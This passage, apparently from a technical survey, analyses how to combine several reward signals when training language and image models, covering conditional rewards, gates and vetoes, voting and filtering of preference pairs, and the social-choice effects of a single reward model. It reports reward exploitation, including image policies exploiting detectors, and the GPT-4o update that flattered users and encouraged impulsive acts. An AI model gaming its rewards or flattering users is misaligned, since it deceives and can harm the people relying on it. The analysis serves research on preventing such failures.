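A policy can also favour whichever reward is easiest to raise. In the mathematics experiment described above, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Moderate cuts to the weight on length had little effect. When Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

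They then made the length reward conditional:

length reward = 1 if the answer is within the limit and correct, and 0 otherwise.

If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point, adding them gives a short wrong answer and a long correct one the same score of 1. If only correct answers can earn the brevity point, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2.

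Making the length reward conditional on correctness also removes the incentive to shorten answers to questions that the policy cannot solve. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by the spread of the weighted length reward, which cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. A conditional length reward is zero for all of these answers, so it has no effect. This difference may not explain the mathematics results, because those runs used a method that filters out some uninformative groups.

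With the condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the model's 55.4 per cent before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, still far below the original 85.6 per cent. GRPO also became more accurate, at 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of its answers were too long. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the weight on the conditional reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

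Conditioning works best when the easy quality has little value without the hard one. For example, a short proof is useless if it is wrong. But an attractive image that misses one requested detail may still be worth having, so withholding all credit for its beauty would discard useful information. If the policy rarely meets the condition, it also receives the easy reward too rarely to learn much from it.

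A more complex reward can also count only when an output meets an easily checked condition. Ye and colleagues counted the reward for good writing only if a caption was between half and twice as long as a reference caption. They compared this with a penalty that grew steadily outside an accepted range of lengths.

| Length rule | Correct and complete | Useful for answering questions | Preferred in comparisons | Average words or tokens |
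|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Gradual penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
| Condition on the writing reward | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |

The condition did better on two of the three benchmarks and nearly as well on the third. Raising the upper length limit to three times the reference length improved correctness and usefulness slightly, but the preference score fell to −62.7. Removing the writing reward had a similar effect, and captions grew to an average length of 375. The benchmarks thus measure different qualities, and no setting was best on all three.

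### Gates and vetoes for image generation

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combine normalisation with conditions that depend on the prompt. They work with Arena, a company that ranks models by having people compare two outputs without knowing which model made each one.

Their recipe uses three main rewards:

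- **Preference** comes from a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes, or from PickScore, a public alternative.
- **Faithfulness** is the share of "yes" answers that a vision-language model gives to a checklist of requested details, with about 18 questions per prompt.
- **Constraint** uses a similar checklist to penalise additions that the user did not ask for.

Ban and colleagues normalise each reward separately, as in GDPO, but over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. They then add the rewards with equal weights, subject to a gate and a veto.

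A language model classifies each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the gate applies the constraint reward only to strict prompts. A request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. In an Impressionist picture of a country road, adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate creative choice, but a constraint reward would penalise it.

The veto deals with known exploits. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of an early model and found two recurring problems: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism in images that should have looked like drawings. They built a detector for each problem. If z is the normalised preference reward, the policy receives

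z − v × max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A preference reward of 1.5 therefore becomes 0 when a detector finds garbled text, while a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5. Avoiding the exploit earns nothing extra, so the policy cannot raise its reward simply by pleasing the detector.

Another classifier decides which detectors are relevant to a prompt. Photographic realism, for example, is a fault in a storybook illustration but not in a portrait meant to look like a photograph.

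Finally, Ban and colleagues averaged the parameters of two image generators, one trained with the veto and one without. The models had failed on mostly different prompts.

The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred each version to the original FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator, on 1,000 prompts.

| Training signal | With Arena's reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
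| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Constraint added for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraint added for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Gated constraint, with detectors as an extra reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Gated constraint, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the gated and veto models | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Ban and colleagues state that a plain weighted average works less well than their recipe, but they did not test one with the same rewards. Their closest baseline, a weighted mix of other rewards trained in stages, won 29.0 per cent of comparisons. Comparisons between versions of their recipe are more informative because only one part changes at a time.

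Applying the constraint reward to every prompt, rather than only to strict prompts, lowered the win rate by 3.7 percentage points with Arena's reward model and 6.1 with PickScore. With PickScore, applying it to every prompt was worse than not using it at all. The same was true with Arena's reward model on a separate set of 791 prompts, where the win rate was 49.9 per cent with the constraint reward on every prompt, 55.6 without it and 56.3 with it only on strict prompts. In one example, applying the reward to every prompt had removed harmless background details and left a flat white field.

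These results are direct evidence that a reward can measure its target accurately and still penalise legitimate creative choices when it applies everywhere. The extra flowers are unrequested, so making the constraint scorer more accurate would not help.

The gate is also sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5 per cent of cases. But they judged 20 of the 120 prompts it had labelled strict to be neutral or open, so the gate may still penalise acceptable additions on about one in six of the prompts where it is active.

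The veto's advantage over an extra reward was larger, at 10.9 points with Arena's reward model and 15.2 with PickScore. The veto did not raise the overall win rate compared with having no detectors, but it produced a model with different strengths, which made the final averaging more useful. Averaging two checkpoints from the same training run gave a smaller improvement with Arena's reward model and none with PickScore.

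People's votes on Arena's public leaderboard support the recipe as a whole. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 before training and 1202.1 after all the stages, with margins of error of about 14 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 69 points means people would prefer the trained model about 60 per cent of the time. Ideogram 4, a stronger image generator, rose from 1204 to 1223.5 with the gate but no veto. Ban and colleagues ran each version with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Win rates also do not measure how much the images differ from one another.

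### How user feedback made ChatGPT sycophantic

The best-documented failure of combined rewards in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

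OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the effect.

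Adding a second reward can weaken the first, even if the first keeps the same weight. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, adding an unrelated reward with the same spread reduces the first reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71. OpenAI has not published its weights or method, so outsiders cannot calculate the effect in this case. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and named changes to memory and fresher data as other possible contributors.

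Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined update also did well in standard evaluations and in a small trial with users. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to training, so they were poorly suited to revealing flaws in that feedback. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

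Putting the rewards on the same scale would not necessarily have prevented this. The ratings accurately recorded that people liked the answers, but liking an answer is different from benefiting from it. A veto would have required a way to detect sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for at the time. The company has since promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not commit to using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only for evaluation.

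A later case shows that the effects of a reward can spread beyond the setting it was designed for. OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had the "Nerdy" personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. A gate like the one Ban and colleagues use limits where a reward applies, but what the policy learns there may still affect its responses to other prompts.

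## Majority votes and agreement filters in preference data

GRPO and similar methods combine rewards while the policy trains. DPO learns from pairs in which one output is already labelled as preferred, so a developer with several scorers must resolve disagreements between them earlier, when labelling the pairs. Much of the research on this concerns image generators, because automatic labels for images are cheap. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a dataset the size of Pick-a-Pic costs about $50,000 with human labels and $200 with automatic ones.

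Suppose a prompt asks for a red bicycle. Image A is a plain photograph of a red bicycle, and image B is a beautiful photograph of an orange one. The table gives invented scores from three scorers. The last column divides each gap by the scorer's usual spread.

| Scorer | Image A | Image B | Gap (A − B) | Usual spread | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt matching | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
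| Overall preference | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Beauty | 5.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |

B wins on the sum of the raw scores, 7.60 to 6.32, mainly because beauty has the largest scale. B also wins by 0.6 after normalisation, because it is much more beautiful. But A wins a majority vote by two to one.

### One vote per scorer

Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, label pairs by majority vote. For a pair of images, scorer k casts the vote

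sₖ = +1 if it scores image 1 at least as high as image 2, and −1 otherwise,

and the label is

s = sign(s₁ + … + s_K).

If s is +1, DPO treats image 1 as the winner, and if s is −1, it treats image 2 as the winner.

Multiplying all the beauty scores by 100 would not change any votes, so no scorer can dominate because of its scale. But the label does not show how much higher each scorer rated one image than the other, or why the minority disagreed. Image A would still win if B's beauty score were five points higher. Training then makes images like B less likely, and may discourage B's lighting and composition along with its wrong colour.

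A three-to-one vote also produces the same label as a unanimous one. If the developer instead summed a separate DPO loss for each of the four scorers, the dissenting vote would still count. The total loss for a 3–1 pair is lowest when the policy's implied probability that the majority's choice wins is 75 per cent, whereas a majority label keeps pushing that probability towards 100 per cent. Tamboli and colleagues regard the partial cancellation between the scorers' losses as a flaw that slows training. That is reasonable if the dissenting scorer is wrong, but a weaker push is appropriate if it has detected a real strength of the losing image.

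Ties are also a problem, because BalancedDPO uses four scorers: HPS and PickScore, which predict overall human preference; CLIP Score for prompt matching; and the Aesthetic Score. If their votes were independent coin tosses, 37.5 per cent of pairs would split 2–2. Real scorers agree more often, but they will still tie on some pairs. The formula gives s = 0 for a tie, which makes the loss constant, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. But the accompanying text sets s to −1 whenever image 1 lacks a majority, so image 2 would win a tie. If the order of the images is arbitrary, tied pairs would then get effectively random labels.

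In a panel of four, one scorer can turn a narrow win into a tie but can never change the winner. This matters most for the Aesthetic Score, which correlates only weakly with the other three scorers. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations on Pick-a-Pic data of 0.42 to 0.47 among PickScore, CLIP Score and a version of HPS, but only −0.07 to 0.11 between each of these and the Aesthetic Score. The vote is therefore less balanced than the number of scorers suggests.

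Karthik and colleagues preserve more information by using vote shares. Five scorers compare images from several generators, and each image's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four images per prompt, an image takes part in 15 comparisons, so 12 wins would give it a score of 0.8. Training then penalises the policy more for reversing the best and worst images than for reversing the middle two. This method distinguishes a narrow majority from a unanimous one, but it still ignores how far apart each scorer rates two images.

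### How well voting worked

Tamboli and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on the same pairs labelled in several ways. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, according to each scorer.

| Source of the label | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 89.9% | 49.5% | 56.9% | 14.5% |
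| CLIP alone | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| PickScore alone | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Aesthetic Score alone | 52.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| One scorer chosen at random at each step | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

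The majority vote beat both sums on all four measures. Normalising the scores closed most of the gap on HPS and PickScore, but not on CLIP. BalancedDPO also beat Diffusion-DPO, the usual version of DPO for image generators, in 66 to 73 per cent of comparisons, depending on the scorer.

These results are weaker evidence for voting than they look. The same four scorers labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the win rates cannot reveal errors that the scorers share. For each measure, the comparison used only the best of five images per prompt. No humans evaluated the results. Some of the baseline results are also strange. The model trained on PickScore alone lost to the original model on PickScore, and the one trained on CLIP alone did far worse on CLIP than the majority-vote model. These runs may have been noisy or poorly tuned. The paper also describes the raw-sum baseline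 once as a sum of scores and once as a sum of losses.

BalancedDPO's full result needed both majority voting and regular updates to the reference model. The method replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps, which lets the policy drift much further from the original model over 2,000 steps. Without these updates, majority voting achieved only 63.0 per cent on HPS and 47.1 per cent on PickScore, below Diffusion-DPO's 70.7 and 56.2 per cent. With the updates and only one scorer, the model reached 82.5 per cent on HPS but 43.4 per cent on aesthetics.

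On the larger generator SDXL, BalancedDPO won 98 per cent of comparisons with the original model on HPS but only 44 per cent on aesthetics, so training on consensus labels did not preserve every quality. Tamboli and colleagues did not measure diversity. They show some variation across five random seeds for several prompts, but do not compare it with the original model's.

### Keeping only the pairs on which scorers agree

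An agreement filter drops a pair when its scorers disagree. In the bicycle example, A wins on two measures and B on the third, so a strict filter removes the pair. This avoids training the policy against B's beauty, but the policy also learns nothing about how much beauty is worth giving up for the right colour.

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply such a filter to scores from detailed checklists. A vision-language model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, or 64 about a video, and weighted sums of the answers give a score for each dimension, such as composition or safety. DPO uses a pair only if one output scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. They adopted this rule after finding that ordinary Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic shifted several finer qualities unevenly.

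Adding dimensions makes a strict filter much more selective. If each dimension independently favoured either image with equal probability, one image would win on all of them in 25 per cent of pairs with three dimensions, about 6 per cent with five and 0.4 per cent with nine. Real dimensions are correlated and often tie, so more pairs pass the filter, but as dimensions are added, the pairs that pass are increasingly those in which one image is better all round.

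The best comparison of strict and lenient filters comes from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, whose counts of conflicting pairs appeared earlier. The paper filters the training data for a reward model that judges unfinished images, which still contain noise, and guides the image generator. The filter is meant to remove pairs whose winner has finer detail but matches the prompt less well, because the label could be wrong once noise hides that detail.

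All three filters require the winner to score at least as high as the loser on both measures of prompt matching, but they differ in how far the winner's Aesthetic Score may fall below the loser's. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Filter | Pairs kept | Aesthetic Score | GenEval | PickScore |
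|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 511,840 | 5.772 | 45.66 | 21.49 |
| Winner may not trail on aesthetics | 101,573 | 6.390 | 45.77 | 21.61 |
| Winner may trail by 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.945 | 48.39 | 21.69 |
| Winner may trail by 1 | 201,885 | 5.750 | 48.62 | 21.47 |

All three filters improved GenEval, but the most lenient one slightly lowered PickScore and the aesthetics score. The strictest filter scored highest only on aesthetics. The researchers chose the middle filter because it had the highest PickScore and came within 0.23 points of the best GenEval result.

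The qualities had unequal influence on the reward model even under the strictest agreement filter. The correlation between the model's preferences and the aesthetic gap rose from 0.13 to 0.49, while its correlation with the CLIP gap fell from 0.23 to 0.10. The paper attributes this to the reward model being built from an image generator, which makes visual features easier to learn than prompt matching. When the more beautiful image is almost always preferred, a reward model can learn to predict the label from beauty alone, even though every quality favours the same image.

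The paper shows that filtering can improve a reward model, but it did not measure how filtering affects the diversity of the images that the generator produces.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that keeping only the pairs on which all scorers agree removes every example of a meaningful trade-off. This filter also keeps any pair on which all the scorers make the same mistake.

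### Pareto selection

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, choose pairs without requiring full agreement. They generate 16 images per prompt and convert each scorer's raw scores r into calibrated rewards:

calibrated reward of image i = average of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other images j.

This is the average probability that image i beats another image for the same prompt. It lies between 0 and 1, so the scorers share a scale, but a clear win still counts for more than a narrow one.

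One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward. The winners come from the upper Pareto frontier, the images that no other image dominates. The losers come from a lower frontier of dominated images. Here is an invented example with four images and two rewards.

| Image | Beauty | Prompt matching | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
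| R | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Selecting the images with the highest and lowest mean rewards always makes P the winner and S the loser. Pareto selection can also use Q as a winner, because no image beats it on both rewards, and R as a loser, because P dominates it. It can pair Q with R, although R is more beautiful than Q. The training data then include two kinds of good image instead of one.

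Pareto selection broadens the examples, but the training target is still an average. For each pair, the policy learns to match the difference between the two mean calibrated rewards, which is 0.20 for Q and R. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it would therefore reach the same balance between the rewards however the developer chose the pairs.

Lee and colleagues compared Pareto selection with choosing pairs by summed calibrated rewards. For SDXL, Pareto selection raised the win rate against the original model on beauty from 75.0 to 79.2 per cent, but the win rate on overall preference was 61.2 per cent with both methods. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Pareto selection raised the win rate from 57.8 to 59.0 per cent on overall preference and from 54.3 to 55.7 per cent on prompt matching. Merging three models, each trained on one reward, did slightly better on overall preference,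 at 59.4 per cent. The gains from Pareto selection are fairly small, and the evaluation again used the same scorers as training.

Improvements were much smaller in human ratings than in the scorers' ratings. In a study with 200 prompts per comparison and five raters per pair of images, the full method won 54.5 per cent of the time against SDXL and 52.0 per cent against Diffusion-DPO. The second result is too close to 50 per cent to show a reliable difference. Lee and colleagues did not measure image diversity, so they did not test whether using several kinds of winner increases it.

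*VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor, also rejects weighted sums and geometric means for choosing DPO pairs, aiming to improve both visual appeal and instruction following.

### The unlearning objection

Jang and colleagues argue that the problem is giving each pair a single overall label. If A wins overall, DPO makes A more likely and B less likely, even if B is more beautiful. The policy may then unlearn the qualities that made B attractive. A majority vote does not avoid this, because it also produces a single overall label.

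Their method, MCDPO, keeps the pair and tells the model which image won on each quality. The outcome vector γ has an entry of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. In the bicycle example, with the scorers in the same order as before, A against B has the vector (+1, +1, −1), and B against A has (−1, −1, +1). The loss has two parts:

−log σ(β log(π(A|x, γ) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x, γ) / π_ref(B|x)))

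−log σ(β log(π(B|x, −γ) / π_ref(B|x)) − β log(π(A|x, −γ) / π_ref(A|x))).

The first part raises A over B when the model receives A's outcomes as an extra input, and the second raises B over A when the model receives B's outcomes. B therefore becomes an example of winning on beauty and losing on the other two qualities.

At generation time, the user normally asks for an image that wins on every quality. For an ideal model, Jang and colleagues derive an implicit reward of Σ wᵢγᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward for quality i, wᵢ is its weight, and γᵢ is +1 when the user asks for a win on that quality. The usual request therefore gives an ordinary weighted sum. Conditioning can help the model learn from conflicting pairs, but asking for a win on everything still involves a compromise between the qualities.

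They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 180,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 18 per cent of the dataset. The vector's five entries were the human label, PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the Aesthetic Score. The table shows win rates against the original model. The preference scorers ImageReward and MPS were not used in training.

| Method and pairs | Average of six scorers | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
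|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% | 62.6% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 78.7% | 84.1% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs | 59.0% | 57.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 81.4% | 91.8% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs | 77.0% | 83.2% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Conflicting pairs were poor training data for ordinary DPO. But even the model trained only on them beat the original on all six scorers, so on average it learned less but did not get worse. Tamboli and colleagues' results include a clearer case of unlearning, in which training on HPS labels alone cut the aesthetic win rate to 14.5 per cent.

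Jang and colleagues also offer more direct evidence from pairs on which the human label and the Aesthetic Score conflict. During ordinary DPO, the policy's implicit reward came to agree with the Aesthetic Score on only 35 per cent of these pairs. But a model that agrees with the human label on such a pair must disagree with the Aesthetic Score, so any model that learns the human labels will do badly on this test. The result confirms that the two conflict, but it doesn't show that the images became uglier.

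Filtering is a strong alternative to conditioning. Filtering for conflict-free pairs raised DPO's average by 12 points, and MCDPO added fewer than three more. On the two scorers that neither method had trained on, MCDPO led by 3.7 points on ImageReward and 0.1 on MPS, while the filtered model scored higher on CLIP, which measures prompt matching. MCDPO's main advantage is that it does not need conflict-free pairs, which made up only about 18 per cent of the dataset.

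Some of MCDPO's gain also comes from its other changes to training and generation. It adds new network layers and a stage of supervised training, and it steers each image towards the "win" condition and away from the "lose" condition. A version with the same design but conditioned only on the human label averaged 73.5 per cent, almost seven points above ordinary DPO.

In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, people ranked MCDPO's image first among five models 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for Diffusion-DPO. None of the five was trained on filtered pairs, so the study does not show whether people prefer images from conditioning to images from filtering.

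Users can also ask for a win on one quality alone. Asking only for beauty raised the aesthetic win rate to 95.8 per cent and lowered the CLIP win rate to 49.3 per cent. Asking only for prompt matching raised the CLIP win rate to 59.0 per cent, but the aesthetic win rate stayed at 76.5 per cent, so the model only partly separates the two qualities. Jang and colleagues show sample images for these settings but do not measure diversity.

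## What one reward does when people want different things

Training one reward model on labels from many people is a way of combining their judgements, just as a majority vote combines those of automatic scorers, but developers often don't realise they have made that choice. It matters because much of the disagreement in preference data seems to come from differences in taste rather than careless labelling.

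### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled labels ranks outputs by their Borda scores. The Borda rule is a voting method that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the other candidates. For a given prompt, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer output y to output z, with indifferent people split evenly. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over all outputs z in the comparison, including y itself, with P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the reward-model result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

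The proof is short. Suppose labels are unlimited and the reward model can give each output any score. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each output's reward r(y) is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

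Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a single majority label. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 or 0, apart from ties, and the average becomes the share of head-to-head contests that y wins. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule.

Borda and Copeland can pick different winners. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the other 45 per cent prefer Y to Z and Z to X. Y wins 45 per cent of comparisons with X and all comparisons with Z, an average of 72.5 per cent. X wins 55 per cent against each rival. Borda therefore ranks Y first, and everyone has Y as a first or second choice. Copeland ranks X first because it wins both contests, although 45 per cent of people like it least. In this case, using majority labels gives the minority a worse result than using individual labels would.

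Siththaranjan and colleagues' result also implies that annotators sometimes have an incentive to lie about what they want, because lying can change a Borda ranking. If the 55 per cent claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 45 per cent and their favourite, X, comes first.

Real reward models only approximate the Borda rule, because one set of parameters has to score every output. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with a simple linear scoring layer can rank one output below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Training fits the model to all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

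### How a bland output wins

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, and 40 per cent of people like A best, 35 per cent B and 25 per cent C. Everyone's second choice is the fourth output, which is bland, and they are indifferent between the other two. The table shows how often each output wins against each of the others.

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against bland | Borda total |
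|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52.5% | 57.5% | 40% | 1.5 |
| B | 47.5% | – | 55% | 35% | 1.375 |
| C | 42.5% | 45% | – | 25% | 1.125 |
| Bland | 60% | 65% | 75% | – | 2.0 |

For example, A's share against B is the 40 per cent who support A plus half of the 25 per cent who have no preference. Each row's Borda total is the sum of its three shares.

The bland output has the highest total, though it is nobody's first choice. It also beats A, B and C in pairwise comparisons, so majority labels would not change the result. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares gives rewards of about 0.52 to the bland output, 0 to A, −0.13 to B and −0.39 to C. These gaps are modest, but if all four outputs start equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the bland output more than 99 per cent of the time.

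### When the compromise is worth it

Whether this is a bad result depends on how much people like the bland output. Suppose each person values their own group's favourite at 1, the other groups' favourites at 0 and the bland output at v.

| What the policy does | Average value | Value to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the bland output | v | v |
| Always gives A | 0.40 | 0 |
| Samples favourites in proportion to group size | 0.345 | 0.25 |
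| Samples favourites equally often | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shows all three favourites | 1 | 1 |

Sampling in proportion to group size gives an average value of 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, because people get their favourite only when the policy picks it. The bland output is better on average than sampling if v is above 0.345, and better than any single favourite if v is above 0.40. A sensible compromise could easily be worth that much. But if v is only 0.1, training on the pooled labels loses most of the value.

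Showing all three favourites is best for everyone if people don't mind choosing. This works for an image generator that offers several pictures at a time, but not for an assistant that has to send one email.

### What comparisons leave out

People who always choose the output they like more give the same labels whether v is 0.1 or 0.8, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two values. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

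Siththaranjan and colleagues also found conditions under which this problem disappears. If people's values for each output vary around that output's average in the same way, like random noise, the reward model ranks outputs by their average value. But no method that uses only comparisons can do this for every population. Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be safer, since a system optimised to satisfy the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

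Conflicting instructions to annotators can have the same effect as conflicting tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both kinds of label.

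Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that people value outputs between 0 and 1 and choose between them with some randomness, so that the chance of preferring y to z is σ(s × (value of y − value of z)). A larger s means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value it actually achieves, for the least favourable population. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

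(s / 2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ),

which is about 2.5 when s is 5.

A few strong preferences can produce nearly the same comparison labels as many weak ones. Suppose s = 5 and 9.2 per cent of people value one output at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that output at 0 and the others at 0.04. Every comparison then splits about 50–50, so the outputs can't be told apart from the labels alone. Yet the minority's favourite has an average value of 0.092, while each of the others averages 0.036.

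Fitting a reward and optimising it fully has a worse guarantee, with a distortion between 2.5 and 6.4 at s = 5. When the policy must also stay close to the reference model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost all the comparisons involve an output that the reference model hardly ever produces. The fitted reward is accurate for that output but ranks the other two in the wrong order, and the policy has to choose between those two. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

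These worst-case results do not show how much value ordinary training loses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential result still holds when the comparisons use outputs sampled from the reference model.

### Near-duplicate outputs

An output's Borda score depends on which other outputs are in the dataset. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris. The one about romance beats the one about art by 55 to 45 and the one about food by 60 to 40, and art beats food by 68 to 32. Romance comes first, with an average win rate of 57.5 per cent to art's 56.5. If someone adds a reworded copy of the food description, romance's average rises to 58.3 per cent but art's rises to 60.3, so art comes first even though nobody's tastes have changed.

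Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward fitting has this weakness and demonstrated it with a similar test. GPT-4o mini wrote answers to "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original answers gave romance the highest average reward, but with near-duplicates added, art had the highest.

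Procaccia and colleagues designed this test to expose the problem, so it does not show how often near-duplicates matter in practice. But language models tend to express the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in a dataset may reflect how the model writes more than what people want.

Their solution is to give less weight to outputs that have close neighbours. Each output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights. In a two-dimensional illustration, one output has a weight of 0.375. When the researchers add a near-copy of it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other outputs fall only slightly. In the Paris test, this method kept the rewards for all three topics roughly the same.

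The method depends on how developers measure similarity. If the measure rates two short answers as similar because they differ only by the word "not", the method will treat opposite opinions as near-duplicates.

### How minorities fare under one reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well one reward model predicts the choices of two groups as one group grows. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with different instructions for each group.

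| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the two groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted both groups' preferences reasonably well, so those preferences must often have coincided. When one group was twice as large as the other, the model's accuracy for the smaller group was already slightly below chance. Simulated annotators who follow fixed instructions are probably easier to tell apart than real people, so the exact figures may not apply to human annotators.

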